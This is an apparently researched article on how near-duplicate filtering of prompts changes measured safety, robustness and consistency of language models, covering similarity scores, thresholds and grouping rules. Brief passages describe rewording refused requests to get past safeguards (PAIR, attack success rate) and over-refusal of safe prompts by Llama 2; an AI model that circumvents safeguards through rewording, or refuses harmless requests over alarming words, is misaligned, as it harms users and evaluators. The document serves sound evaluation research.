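# How near-duplicate filtering changes the measured robustness and reliability of language models

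## Near-duplicates, paraphrases and consistency scores

Near-duplicate filtering finds groups of closely similar prompts in a dataset and keeps only one or a few from each group. Dataset builders filter both training data for language models and test sets, the fixed lists of prompts researchers use to measure how a model behaves. Filtering a test set can change a model's score, because the score is an average over the prompts that remain.

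Other researchers write a single request in several ways and check whether the model treats all the versions alike. The prompts they add are often the kind that a near-duplicate filter deletes.

### How a safety test works

A safety test consists of a list of prompts, a procedure for labelling each response, and a rate that summarises the labels. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, compare it to a measuring instrument, which can be biased or noisy. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

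A judge, often a second language model, labels each response. Zhou and colleagues show their judge the original harmful request and the response, and have it decide whether the model declined and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content, which counts as unsafe compliance. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) uses a cruder method, searching the response for phrases such as "can't" or "sorry". Judges also differ in strictness. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, grades conservatively, and its evaluation flags many responses in which the model refuses the explicit request but then gives related practical detail.

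The unsafe compliance rate, calculated from the labels, is the share of harmful prompts for which the model gives usable help. Anthropic reports the complement, a harmless response rate, over prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. When testers rewrite or disguise the prompts to get past the model's safeguards, the share of attempts that succeed is called the attack success rate.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing a harmless request. Prompts that test for it sound alarming but are harmless, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", which Beyer and colleagues cite. Testers need to measure the rates of both unsafe compliance and over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would never comply unsafely but would be useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores the balance between the two.

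### Four prompts about memberships

Four harmless prompts are enough to show what a filter has to tell apart.

| Short name | Prompt | Relation to the "cancel" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| cancel | How do I cancel my gym membership? | – |
| end | What do I have to do to end my contract with the gym? | Same request, other words |
| library | How do I cancel my library membership? | Same template, other subject |
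| renew | How do I renew my gym membership? | One word changed, opposite request |

A prompt's intent is the request it contains, regardless of wording. A paraphrase group is a set of prompts that have the same intent but different wording, such as the "cancel" and "end" prompts. The "library" and "renew" prompts each have their own intent.

The "library" and "renew" prompts each share six of their seven words with the "cancel" prompt, while the "end" prompt, which is the real repeat, shares only four. A filter that compared words would therefore delete two separate requests before it reached the repeat.

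Builders therefore often compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), a paper on training models to write formal mathematical proofs, uses embeddings of 3,584 numbers to filter training problems, on the ground that word-matching methods miss lightly reworded copies. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

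*CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on breaking text into separate factual claims, reports a similarity of about 0.93 to 0.95 between "X said Y" and "According to X, Y" using one embedding model. Another model may score the pair differently.

The builder then sets a threshold, the similarity above which two prompts count as near-duplicates. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), the filter discards a new question if its similarity to any question already retained exceeds 0.90. *Pythagoras-Prover* uses a threshold of 0.75. The prompt retained from each group of near-duplicates is called the kept prompt.

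A near-duplicate is a prompt so similar to another, in wording or meaning, that a dataset builder treats the two as one. The two prompts need not share an intent. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The original set contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. These are "library" pairs, because the answers differ (1816 for one town, 1840 for another) and a model can know one and not the other. Haas and colleagues still judged the questions unreasonably similar and thinned them out with a threshold of 0.77.

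### Why builders remove near-duplicates

The first reason is double counting. Suppose a test has ten harmful prompts, but five of them reword the same request, so the test covers only six intents. A model refuses all five rewordings and complies with two of the other five prompts. Its unsafe compliance rate is 2 in 10, or 20 percent. With one prompt per intent, it is 2 in 6, or 33 percent. If the model instead complies with every rewording and refuses everything else, removing the repeats lowers the rate from 50 percent to 17 percent. Repetition can therefore make a model look safer or less safe, depending on which request the test's builder repeated.

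Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, argue that near-copies in a safety dataset can inflate a model's safety score. In their view, each group of near-copies amounts to one malicious intent, so the response to a single member is enough to judge the model on that intent. This argument assumes that models respond to all members of a group in the same way.

Near-duplicate prompts also make testing more expensive. A plain test needs one response and one judgement per prompt, but attacks need far more. PAIR, an automated method in which one model keeps revising a harmful prompt to get past another, takes up to 60 responses from each model. Beyer and colleagues estimate that this requires 60,000 forward passes (runs of the network that each produce one fragment of text) per prompt, not counting the judging. A reworded copy of a prompt already in the set requires the same amount of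 computation again.

The number of near-duplicates in a test doesn't show how far the test could be shortened. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, find that about ten well-chosen prompts can stand in for several whole safety benchmarks, a saving of 97 to 99 percent. They select prompts by the pattern of models' responses, so two prompts can be redundant in this statistical sense while sharing hardly any words.

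Near-duplicates can also make a test seem larger than it is. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a test of 150 prompts in which an attack succeeds on 75. The estimated success rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 42 to 58 percent. That calculation assumes the prompts are independent. If they were really 50 requests in three wordings each, and the model responded the same way to all three, the interval would run from roughly 36 to 64 percent. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information as the related ones, would be 50, so reporting 150 would overstate the test's precision.

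### Why other researchers write paraphrases

Some researchers set out to check whether a model responds alike to every wording of a request. Zhou and colleagues point out that the usual safety test presents each harmful request in one standard English phrasing, and so assumes that this phrasing represents the intent in general. A model that refuses that phrasing may comply with another, which is a serious problem for a safety test because a person who is refused can reword the request.

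Anonto and colleagues study the same problem with harmless requests, where a model accepts one phrasing and refuses a close paraphrase. They note that the usual over-refusal rate scores each prompt in isolation, so it cannot detect this inconsistency. Ordinary users naturally phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a customer service system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

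Averages can hide such changes even when a researcher tests a second wording, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue for factual and mathematical questions in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and after rewording, ten of the correct answers become wrong and ten of the wrong ones become correct. Accuracy is still 80 percent, and only a question-by-question comparison shows that the result changed on a fifth of the questions.

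Such a comparison is fair only if the rewording preserves the intent. If the researcher had grouped the "renew" prompt with the "cancel" prompt, a different response would have been correct, but the test would have counted it as inconsistency. Anonto and colleagues guard against this partly by requiring each rewording to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original. They also reject rewordings that share too many characters with the original, to keep out cosmetic edits. The filters described above use the same kind of score to remove prompts. Their thresholds cannot be compared directly with the 0.60 because the embedding models differ, but a paraphrase similar enough to pass Anonto and colleagues' check may well be a near-duplicate under one of those filters.

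Researchers can also combine the two practices in one dataset. Anonto and colleagues remove duplicates from their source prompts, sample 2,000 of those left, and then generate five variants of each. Zhou and colleagues start from 370 deduplicated requests and give each one five forms, including the original. Unlike accidental repeats, these planned ones come with a record of which prompts belong together, so researchers can count each intent once in the average and still compare its wordings.

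### Robustness and reliability

Writers on the subject use "robustness" and "reliability" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, defines them separately. A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", while a reliable system can perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions.

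A model is robust to prompt wording if its behaviour stays the same when the wording changes but the intent does not. Zhou and colleagues define safety robustness in nearly these terms. Beyer and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a model's ability to stay safe under deliberate attack. Theirs is a harsher standard, so a model that handles rewording well could still fail it.

Reliability is broader than robustness: a model is reliable if a user can count on it across both repeated and reworded use. Repetition alone can expose a failure, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A model may refuse a prompt and then comply with the same prompt a minute later. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

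Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one component of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. By consistency they mean that a model behaves the same way across repeated runs under identical conditions. Paraphrase consistency scores instead measure how often a model behaves the same way across a paraphrase group. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why average accuracy cannot replace either kind of consistency. Of two models with equal accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks in every run, so a developer can find and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

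After near-duplicate filtering, a tester can measure run-to-run variation as well as before by sending a kept prompt a hundred times. But these runs don't show how the model handles the deleted wordings, because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, repeating one phrasing gives no information about the others.

### The question that filtering raises

If a filter worked perfectly and left one prompt per intent, a tester could still compute an average safety score but couldn't measure whether the model responds consistently to different wordings. Two common measures would also reduce to ordinary averages. The any-wording failure rate (the share of intents on which the model fails for at least one wording) would become the plain failure rate, and the all-wordings accuracy (the share of questions the model answers correctly in every wording) would become plain accuracy.

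Filtering may both hide brittleness and remove double counting in the same dataset. If a model handles the "cancel" and "end" prompts identically, deleting one of them only removes a repeat. If the model handles them differently, the score for that intent depends on which wording the builder kept. Deleting the "library" or "renew" prompt causes a different problem, because the test loses a separate request while every paraphrase group stays the same size.

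No published experiment appears to have varied the filter on a test set and then measured consistency on the remaining prompts. Any estimate of the effect therefore has to combine separate evidence on how often filters catch true rewordings, rather than prompts that only look similar, and how often models respond differently to the rewordings that filters catch.

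## How the similarity of two prompts is scored

A near-duplicate filter scores the similarity of each pair of prompts, then applies a threshold. The scores that take the least compute compare characters or words. Embeddings, entailment models and language-model judges take more compute and come closer to comparing intents, but each still misses some paraphrases.

### Scores based on words

The simplest test is exact match after normalisation. The builder converts every prompt to lower case, collapses repeated spaces, strips punctuation from the ends and merges any prompts that are now identical. "How do I cancel my gym membership?" and "how do I cancel my gym membership" become the same string. The test misses every paraphrase that changes the wording, so both prompts would be kept if one of them also included "please".

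Jaccard overlap tolerates small edits. The builder splits each prompt into short word sequences, here pairs of neighbouring words, and divides the number of sequences that two prompts share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The "cancel" prompt has six word pairs: "how do", "do I", "I cancel", "cancel my", "my gym" and "gym membership". The "library" prompt shares four of them, and together the two prompts contain eight distinct pairs, so J is 4/8, or 0.50. The "renew" prompt also scores 0.50. The "end" prompt has the same intent as the "cancel" prompt but shares only "do I" with it, so it scores 1/17, or 0.06.

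Computing the Jaccard overlap for every pair of texts is slow when a dataset has millions of them, so builders of large datasets estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each word pair into a number that looks random, and the builder stores only the smallest number for each prompt. Every word pair found in either prompt is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two stored numbers match only if that word pair occurs in both prompts. The probability of a match is therefore J. The builder repeats this with, for example, 128 hash functions and uses the share of matches as the estimate. For the "cancel" and "library" prompts, about 64 of the 128 should match, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04. MinHash misses the same paraphrases as Jaccard overlap, and it is unnecessary for a safety test with only a few hundred prompts.

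TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. A word's weight in a prompt is its count in that prompt multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of prompts in the dataset and n is the number that contain the word. The builder then takes the cosine between the two prompts' lists of weights. If the dataset held only the four membership prompts, "do", "I" and "my" would have a weight of zero because they occur in all four, while "cancel" would have a weight of ln(4/2), or 0.69.

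| Score against the "cancel" prompt | end | library | renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same intent? | yes | no | no |
| Exact match | no | no | no |
| Jaccard overlap of word pairs | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

TF-IDF treats different words as unrelated, so it could not match "cancel" with "end" or "membership" with "contract" even with the different weights that a larger dataset would produce.

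Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods in sequence to filter prompts for *Cookie-Bench*, a test of how well models build web pages. After exact matching, they used SimHash, which gives each text a short string of bits, so that similar texts have strings that differ in few places. They then computed TF-IDF cosines over short sequences of characters, intending to catch reordered phrases and synonyms. Exact matching and SimHash reduced 1,000 candidate prompts to 965, and the TF-IDF step removed one more. That step may have removed only one because the pool had few paraphrases left, or because it missed them.

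### Scores based on meaning

The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings contain more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, built 255 sets of multiple-choice questions that can be used to compare embeddings with word matching. Each set has a reference question, two rewordings and two distractors that use similar words to ask something else. One reference question asks what process converts glucose into energy in cells. A rewording asks which process produces ATP from sugar molecules, and a distractor asks what process stores glucose in cells. Jaccard overlap of word pairs matched 4.5 percent of the rewordings and 53.7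 percent of the distractors. MiniLM, a small embedding model, did much better, matching 54.1 percent of the rewordings and 21.1 percent of the distractors. A much larger embedding model, gte-Qwen2-7B, did worse than MiniLM, matching 26.9 percent of the rewordings and 33.5 percent of the distractors.

Two-way entailment is a stricter test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model reads both texts together and estimates the probability that one entails the other. The builder runs the model in both directions and takes the lower value. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026), a paper on finding contradictory passages, gives an example that shows why both directions matter. "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200" entail each other. A version that also mentions 200 dogs entails the original,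 but the original does not entail it. If the model gave the two directions probabilities of 0.97 and 0.05, the two-way score would be 0.05 and the filter would keep both sentences.

Two-way entailment applies only to statements that can be true or false. Most prompts are questions or instructions, so the builder first has to turn them into statements such as "The user wants to cancel a gym membership". The method also misses paraphrases in which one version adds an incidental detail, such as the user having just moved house.

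A language model can also judge directly whether two prompts are the same. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked their question sets by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash whether two questions had the same answer, and then had experts correct the mistakes. The instruction matters because two questions with the same answer can have different intents. Their published examples include a question about the effect of government spending on aggregate demand and a distractor about its effect on government debt. Spending increases both, so a judge that followed the instruction literally would count the two questions as the same. For the membership prompts, a builder could instead ask whether one response would satisfy both users. A good judge should then match the "cancel" prompt with "end" but not with "library" or "renew".

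A judge can recognise a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, unless doing so requires knowledge the judge lacks, such as the meaning of a slang term. The main obstacle is the number of pairs to judge, which is 499,500 for a dataset of 1,000 prompts. A builder would therefore normally use a faster score to shortlist pairs for the judge, and any paraphrase that score misses never reaches the judge.

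### Negations that score as near-duplicates

Embedding similarity can be higher for two sentences with opposite meanings than for two that mean the same thing. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists small edits that a filter based on meaning would have to reject as matches: attaching a modifier to a different noun, swapping who does what to whom, and changing what a sentence negates.

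*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives similarity scores from nine embedding models for a headline, a paraphrase and a simple negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives similar figures for MPNet, a widely used model.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Meaning | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
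| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity | same | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity | The same sentence, negated | opposite | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Global warming is real | There is no doubt that global warming is real | same | 0.78 |
| Global warming is real | Global warming is a hoax | opposite | 0.81 |

Eight of Cao's nine models scored the negated headline above the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them the same score. Results on this example were worse than average. Cao also took a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and negated the first sentence of each pair. The negation scored closer to the first sentence than the paraphrase did in about 23 percent of the pairs with the highest ratings, and in about 52 percent of the pairs that people rated as roughly equivalent.

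Banerjee and Usbeck found far fewer such errors. They paraphrased Wikipedia sentences by machine-translating them into German and back, and cosine similarity ranked a contradicting sentence above the paraphrase in only 1.2 percent of cases. Most of their contradictions change a number or a name, so the results are not strictly comparable with Cao's. But back-translation leaves most of a sentence's words in place, so the low error rate suggests that the errors depend on how far a paraphrase departs from the original wording.

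Banerjee and Usbeck also argue that cosine similarity cannot express contradiction even in principle, because closeness carries over from one pair to the next and contradiction does not. Two sentences that agree can both contradict a third. This argument does not apply to near-duplicate filtering, because two prompts that each have the same intent as a third also have the same intent as each other. An embedding model could in theory place all wordings of one intent close together and everything else further away, but the evidence shows that current models often don't.

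### An audit of cosine thresholds

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (August 2026), Frias audited software that embeds two texts and compares their cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. Such software includes filters that remove redundant documents and guards that check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing.

Frias first measured how many words the texts share, using the Jaccard overlap of single words. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, so reversals had an overlap of about 0.715 with the original. Full restatements in new words had an overlap of about 0.062. The membership prompts follow the same pattern, with 0.75 for "renew" and 0.29 for "end". Frias also compared reversals with restatements for 20 original sentences and nine embedding set-ups, and in all 180 cases the reversal changed the embedding less than the restatement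 did.

That comparison cannot separate meaning from wording, because the two change together. Frias therefore built four variants of each original sentence, combining high or low word overlap with the same or the opposite meaning. For the instruction "Keep the window open overnight", the variants could be:

| | Same meaning | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High word overlap | Keep the window open all night | Keep the window closed overnight |
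| Low word overlap | Nobody should shut it before morning | Please shut it when you go to bed |

The full test had 80 pairs, with ten for each combination of meaning and word overlap in each of two tasks. Frias calculated how often a same-meaning pair scored above an opposite-meaning pair when both had similar word overlap. Chance is 0.5, and the nine set-ups ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. When the reversals and paraphrases both had high overlap, the two best set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90, so the scores of some embedding models do reflect a reversal. But wording had a much stronger effect, as high-overlap pairs scored above low-overlap pairs at a rate of 0.975 to 1.000 in every set-up.

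Frias tested five fixed thresholds from existing software, which performed close to chance. Across 90 combinations of threshold, set-up and task, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on same-meaning pairs and on opposite-meaning pairs) was 0.525, with a range of 0.450 to 0.700. The best threshold for high-overlap pairs typically differed from the best one for low-overlap pairs by 0.264, so no single value suited both.

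The audit included one near-duplicate filter, from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Frias found that 20 to 90 percent of the time, it dropped the document that disagreed with the original. A guard in production use did worse, missing all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. One of these changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608. The guard also approved all 15 faithful rewordings, so its threshold was too lenient to reject anything. Even the best possible threshold would have had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. The guard scored worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities, not on negation.

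The audit is small. One annotator labelled the pairs, and one model generated the texts, which are all short software or clinical instructions. The exact error rates may not carry over to safety prompts, but the influence of wording appeared in every set-up.

### Attempted repairs

Cao's repair leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations. On average, this raised the share of cases in which a model scored the paraphrase above the negation from 77 to 82 percent, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test with antonyms and double negations, where guessing gives 33 percent, weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59 to 74 percent.

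Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on about 248,000 examples to place each sentence closer to hedged versions of itself and further from its negations. The similarity score for "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the model's average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54. Its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its retrieval and clustering scores each fell by about seven points. Retrieval and clustering are the tasks most like finding near-duplicates, so a filter that used this model might mistake fewer opposites for duplicates but miss more paraphrases.

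Frias tested quicker repairs on texts from a separate writing session. Switching to the embedding model that had done best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.433. A rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap reached 0.750 on the texts used to fit it and 0.533 on the new ones. An entailment model's ranking score also fell, from 0.831 on the earlier texts to 0.533 on the new ones, which is near chance. There were only 40 new pairs, so this result does not rule out entailment in general, but it shows that a repair can look successful on its developer's own examples and fail on others.

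### Shared templates

Prompts written from the same template are similar before anyone looks at their subjects. As a simplified model, suppose an embedding is the sum of a template part, which two prompts share, and a subject part at right angles to it. If the two subjects are unrelated, and the template and subject parts have lengths t and s, the cosine similarity is

t² / (t² + s²)

The similarity is 0.5 if the two parts are equally long, 0.8 if the template part is twice as long, and 0.9 if it is three times as long. Two unrelated requests in a long enough template can therefore score above a high threshold. Real embeddings don't split cleanly into these two parts, but the formula shows why a filter scored the questions about Colombian municipalities as similar. A builder who knows the template can remove it before computing the embeddings.

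A builder cannot reuse one embedding model's similarity threshold with another, partly because unrelated sentences get different scores from different models. Cao found that sentence pairs people rated as having almost nothing in common mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.8, but between 0.6 and 1 with the E5 family of embedding models.

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on shortening tests, shows the two arithmetic problems that its embeddings rated most similar. Both concern the lockers of Timothy, Zack and Peter, with the same ratios between the sizes. The first gives the size of Peter's locker and asks for Timothy's, and the second gives Timothy's and asks for Peter's. Wang and colleagues treat the pair as redundant, but the answers are 40 and 3 cubic inches, and a model that multiplies correctly in the first problem may still divide wrongly in the second.

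### Safe and unsafe prompts with similar words

Some safety tests contain similar prompts on purpose. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) becomes "kill a person". The test can show whether a model responds to what the user is asking for or to alarming words in the prompt. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

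A near-duplicate filter could easily merge such a pair. The two phrases above have a word-pair overlap of 0.25, and adding "How can I" to the start of both raises it to 0.57. Embeddings may separate them better, because a program and a person are different subjects, but whoever builds the filter would have to check this for the embedding model they use.

Merging the pair would remove the comparison the test depends on. A model that refuses any prompt containing the word "kill" gets the unsafe prompt right and the safe one wrong, which exposes the problem. If the filter keeps only the unsafe prompt, the model gets a perfect score. If the filter keeps only the safe one, the tester sees an over-refusal but cannot tell whether the model is reacting to a word or refusing everything.

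Builders can prevent this by filtering the safe and unsafe prompts separately. Röttger and colleagues also limited repetition by hand within each type of prompt, for instance by never using the same word with a double meaning twice, which removed accidental repeats but kept the deliberate contrasts between safe and unsafe prompts.

### Similarity defined by behaviour

Two prompts can also count as similar because models respond to them in similar ways. Wang and colleagues record which models answer each question correctly, then calculate the correlation between the records for two questions. Suppose that, of six models, the first three answer question A correctly and only the first two answer question B correctly. The correlation is 0.71, whatever the questions are about. The pair they present as most similar on this measure is a problem about silver and gold pesos and one about marks in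 a history test. Their subjects are unrelated, but both problems take several steps of arithmetic.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a finer measure, which they call predictive similarity. They take the probabilities that one model assigns to possible next pieces of text while it processes the correct answer, average them over the answer, and compare the averages p and q for two questions:

S = exp(−(τ/2) [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)])

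D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. τ sets the scale. With τ = 1 and two possible outcomes, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a similarity of 0.96, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) give a similarity of 0.29.

On the question sets described above, predictive similarity matched 77.7 percent of the rewordings and only 2.1 percent of the distractors, well ahead of MiniLM. Part of the advantage probably comes from using the correct answers, which the rewordings share and the distractors mostly don't. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues added the answers to another embedding model's input, it matched 52.9 percent of the rewordings, up from 22.7 percent. Measures based on patterns of success across many models varied widely. One that correlates the models' confidence in the correct answer matched 47.5 percent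 of the rewordings, while one based on item response theory, the statistical method that lets about ten prompts replace whole safety benchmarks, matched 0.8 percent.

Behavioural measures also depend on which models supply the responses, so two questions that are near-duplicates for one model may not be for another. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared predictive similarities between models of the same family and found an average rank correlation of 0.58, with 0.67 for Llama models and 0.38 for Gemma models.

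A behavioural filter, which scores two prompts as similar when models respond to them alike, would also bias a test of consistency. It would delete the pairs of paraphrases that models handle consistently and keep the rest, making models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

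## How a threshold and a grouping rule decide which prompts are kept

After scoring the similarity of every pair of prompts, a builder links the pairs whose scores exceed the threshold. A prompt can be linked to two others that aren't linked to each other, so the links alone don't determine which prompts to delete. The builder also needs a rule for forming groups and a rule for choosing which prompt to keep.

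Take three prompts, with invented similarities and a threshold of 0.90:

- A: How do I cancel my gym membership?
- B: How do I cancel or pause my gym membership?
- C: How do I pause my gym membership?

A and B have a similarity of 0.91, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.78. B is therefore linked to both A and C, while A and C count as different requests.

### Grouping rules

A greedy pass goes through the prompts in order and keeps each one unless it is too similar to a prompt already kept.

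```
kept = empty list
for each prompt p, in order:
    if sim(p, k) <= t for every k in kept:
        add p to kept
```

Suppose prompt B is too similar to both A and C, but A and C are not too similar to each other. The filter goes through the prompts in order and keeps each one only if its similarity to every prompt already kept is at most the threshold. If it starts with A or C, it keeps both and deletes B. If it starts with B, it deletes the other two. Four of the six possible orders keep A and C, and two keep only B, so sorting the file differently can change both the size and the content of the test. In every order, no two kept prompts have a similarity above the threshold, and every deleted prompt has a similarity above it with at least one kept prompt. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to generate new versions of school mathematics problems, accepting a version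 only if its similarity to the original problem and to every version already accepted is at most 0.85.

The connected-groups rule puts two prompts together if any chain of links joins them.

```
link every pair with sim > t
groups = sets of prompts joined by chains of links
keep one prompt from each group
```

A, B and C form one group, so the builder keeps one prompt whatever their order. Without B, the builder would have kept both A and C. Adding a prompt to the unfiltered dataset can therefore make the filtered dataset smaller.

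The prompts at the ends of a chain can also have a similarity well below the threshold. If two prompts each have a similarity to a third that is exactly at the threshold t, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2t² − 1, because the angle between their embeddings can be twice the angle between either one and the third. That is 0.62 for a threshold of 0.90 and 0.13 for 0.75. Longer chains allow even lower values.

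DBSCAN, a density clustering method, limits chaining by letting a group grow only through prompts that have at least m prompts within a set distance. The builder chooses m and the distance, which is usually 1 minus the similarity threshold.

```
core = prompts with at least m prompts within distance 1 - t
       (counting the prompt itself)
groups = core prompts joined by chains of links
attach every other prompt to a core prompt within 1 - t, if any
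keep one prompt per group, and every unattached prompt
```

With m set to 3, B is a core prompt and its group includes A and C. With m set to 4, the dataset has no core prompts and all three prompts are kept, even though two pairs exceed the threshold. With m set to 1 or 2, the result is the same as for connected groups.

In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*, Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) applied DBSCAN to questions people had typed into a medical chatbot. They set the distance limit at 0.25, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.75. DBSCAN sorted the 1,298 questions into 1,077 groups, and they kept one question from each, which reduced the set by 17 percent.

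Comparing every pair is too slow for the largest datasets. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues designed for data on this scale, first uses k-means to divide the embeddings into clusters, assigning each embedding to the nearest of k centres. It then compares items only within each cluster.

```
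split the embeddings into k clusters with k-means
in each cluster:
    find sets of items with similarity above 1 - eps
    from each set, keep the item farthest from the cluster's centre
```

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran SemDeDup on LAION-400M with 50,000 clusters, which would reduce the comparisons to about 3 × 10¹² if the clusters were equal in size. They set the threshold so that the filter deleted half the images, rather than choosing it to represent a particular degree of similarity.

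The method saves work but misses near-duplicates that fall in different clusters. If A and B are in one cluster and C is in another, the filter keeps C and either A or B. If it keeps B, the filtered dataset still contains B and C, which have a similarity of 0.91.

A builder who needs a fixed number of prompts can do without a threshold and repeatedly delete from the closest pair.

```
while more than N prompts remain:
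    find the two remaining prompts with the highest similarity
    delete one of them
```

If the target is two prompts, the pairs AB and BC tie for closest. Deleting B leaves A and C, but deleting A leaves B and C, which are still near-duplicates. A sensible tie-break is to delete the member of the pair that is closer to its next neighbour, which here is B.

| Method | Prompts kept from A, B and C |
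|---|---|
| Greedy pass from A or C | A and C |
| Greedy pass from B | B |
| Connected groups | any one |
| DBSCAN, minimum of 3 | any one |
| DBSCAN, minimum of 4 | all three |
| SemDeDup, with C in a separate cluster | C, and either A or B |
| Closest-pair removal to two prompts | A and C with the tie-break; otherwise possibly B and one other |

When the builder of a dataset fixes how many prompts to keep, the similarity among those prompts depends on how repetitive the original pool was. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used sentence embeddings to filter the prompts for each of five scenarios, such as travel planning and health education, down to roughly 600, then sampled 300 of those at random. If one scenario's pool was more repetitive than another's, its remaining prompts would be more similar to each other, even though both pools were cut to the same size.

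Some builders use locality-sensitive hashing to avoid comparing every pair, which makes the cut gradual. Suppose a builder has 128 MinHash numbers for each prompt, splits them into 16 bands of eight, and compares two prompts only if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. For a Jaccard overlap of J, the probability that the builder compares the pair is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶

The chance that the hashing finds a pair is 6 percent for an overlap of 0.5, 61 percent for 0.7 and 95 percent for 0.8. If the builder deletes one prompt from every pair that the hashing finds, without calculating the exact overlap, some pairs with an overlap of 0.7 will lose a prompt and others won't. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of unsafe content in the written reasoning of language models, filtered its prompts with MinHash and this kind of hashing. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues,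 2024) combined locality-sensitive hashing with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a family of models that embed whole sentences.

### Choosing the kept prompt

Choosing at random doesn't favour any style of wording, but it adds noise to the score. Suppose a test has 100 groups of paraphrases, and in 20 of them the model fails on half the wordings. If the builder draws one prompt at random from each group, the measured failure rate will be right on average, but the draw alone gives it a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

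Keeping the first prompt seen avoids that noise but favours whichever source the builder loaded first. The prompts in *Chain of Risk* come from seven public collections and range from direct harmful requests to role-play and disguised attacks. If two collections in such a merged file contained near-duplicate prompts, a first-seen rule would keep the wording from the collection loaded first.

Hosseini and colleagues kept each group's medoid, the member with the highest average similarity to the rest. In the example, this is B, which has an average similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.85 each for A and C. This rule favours typical phrasing over unusual phrasing, which matters if a model handles the two differently.

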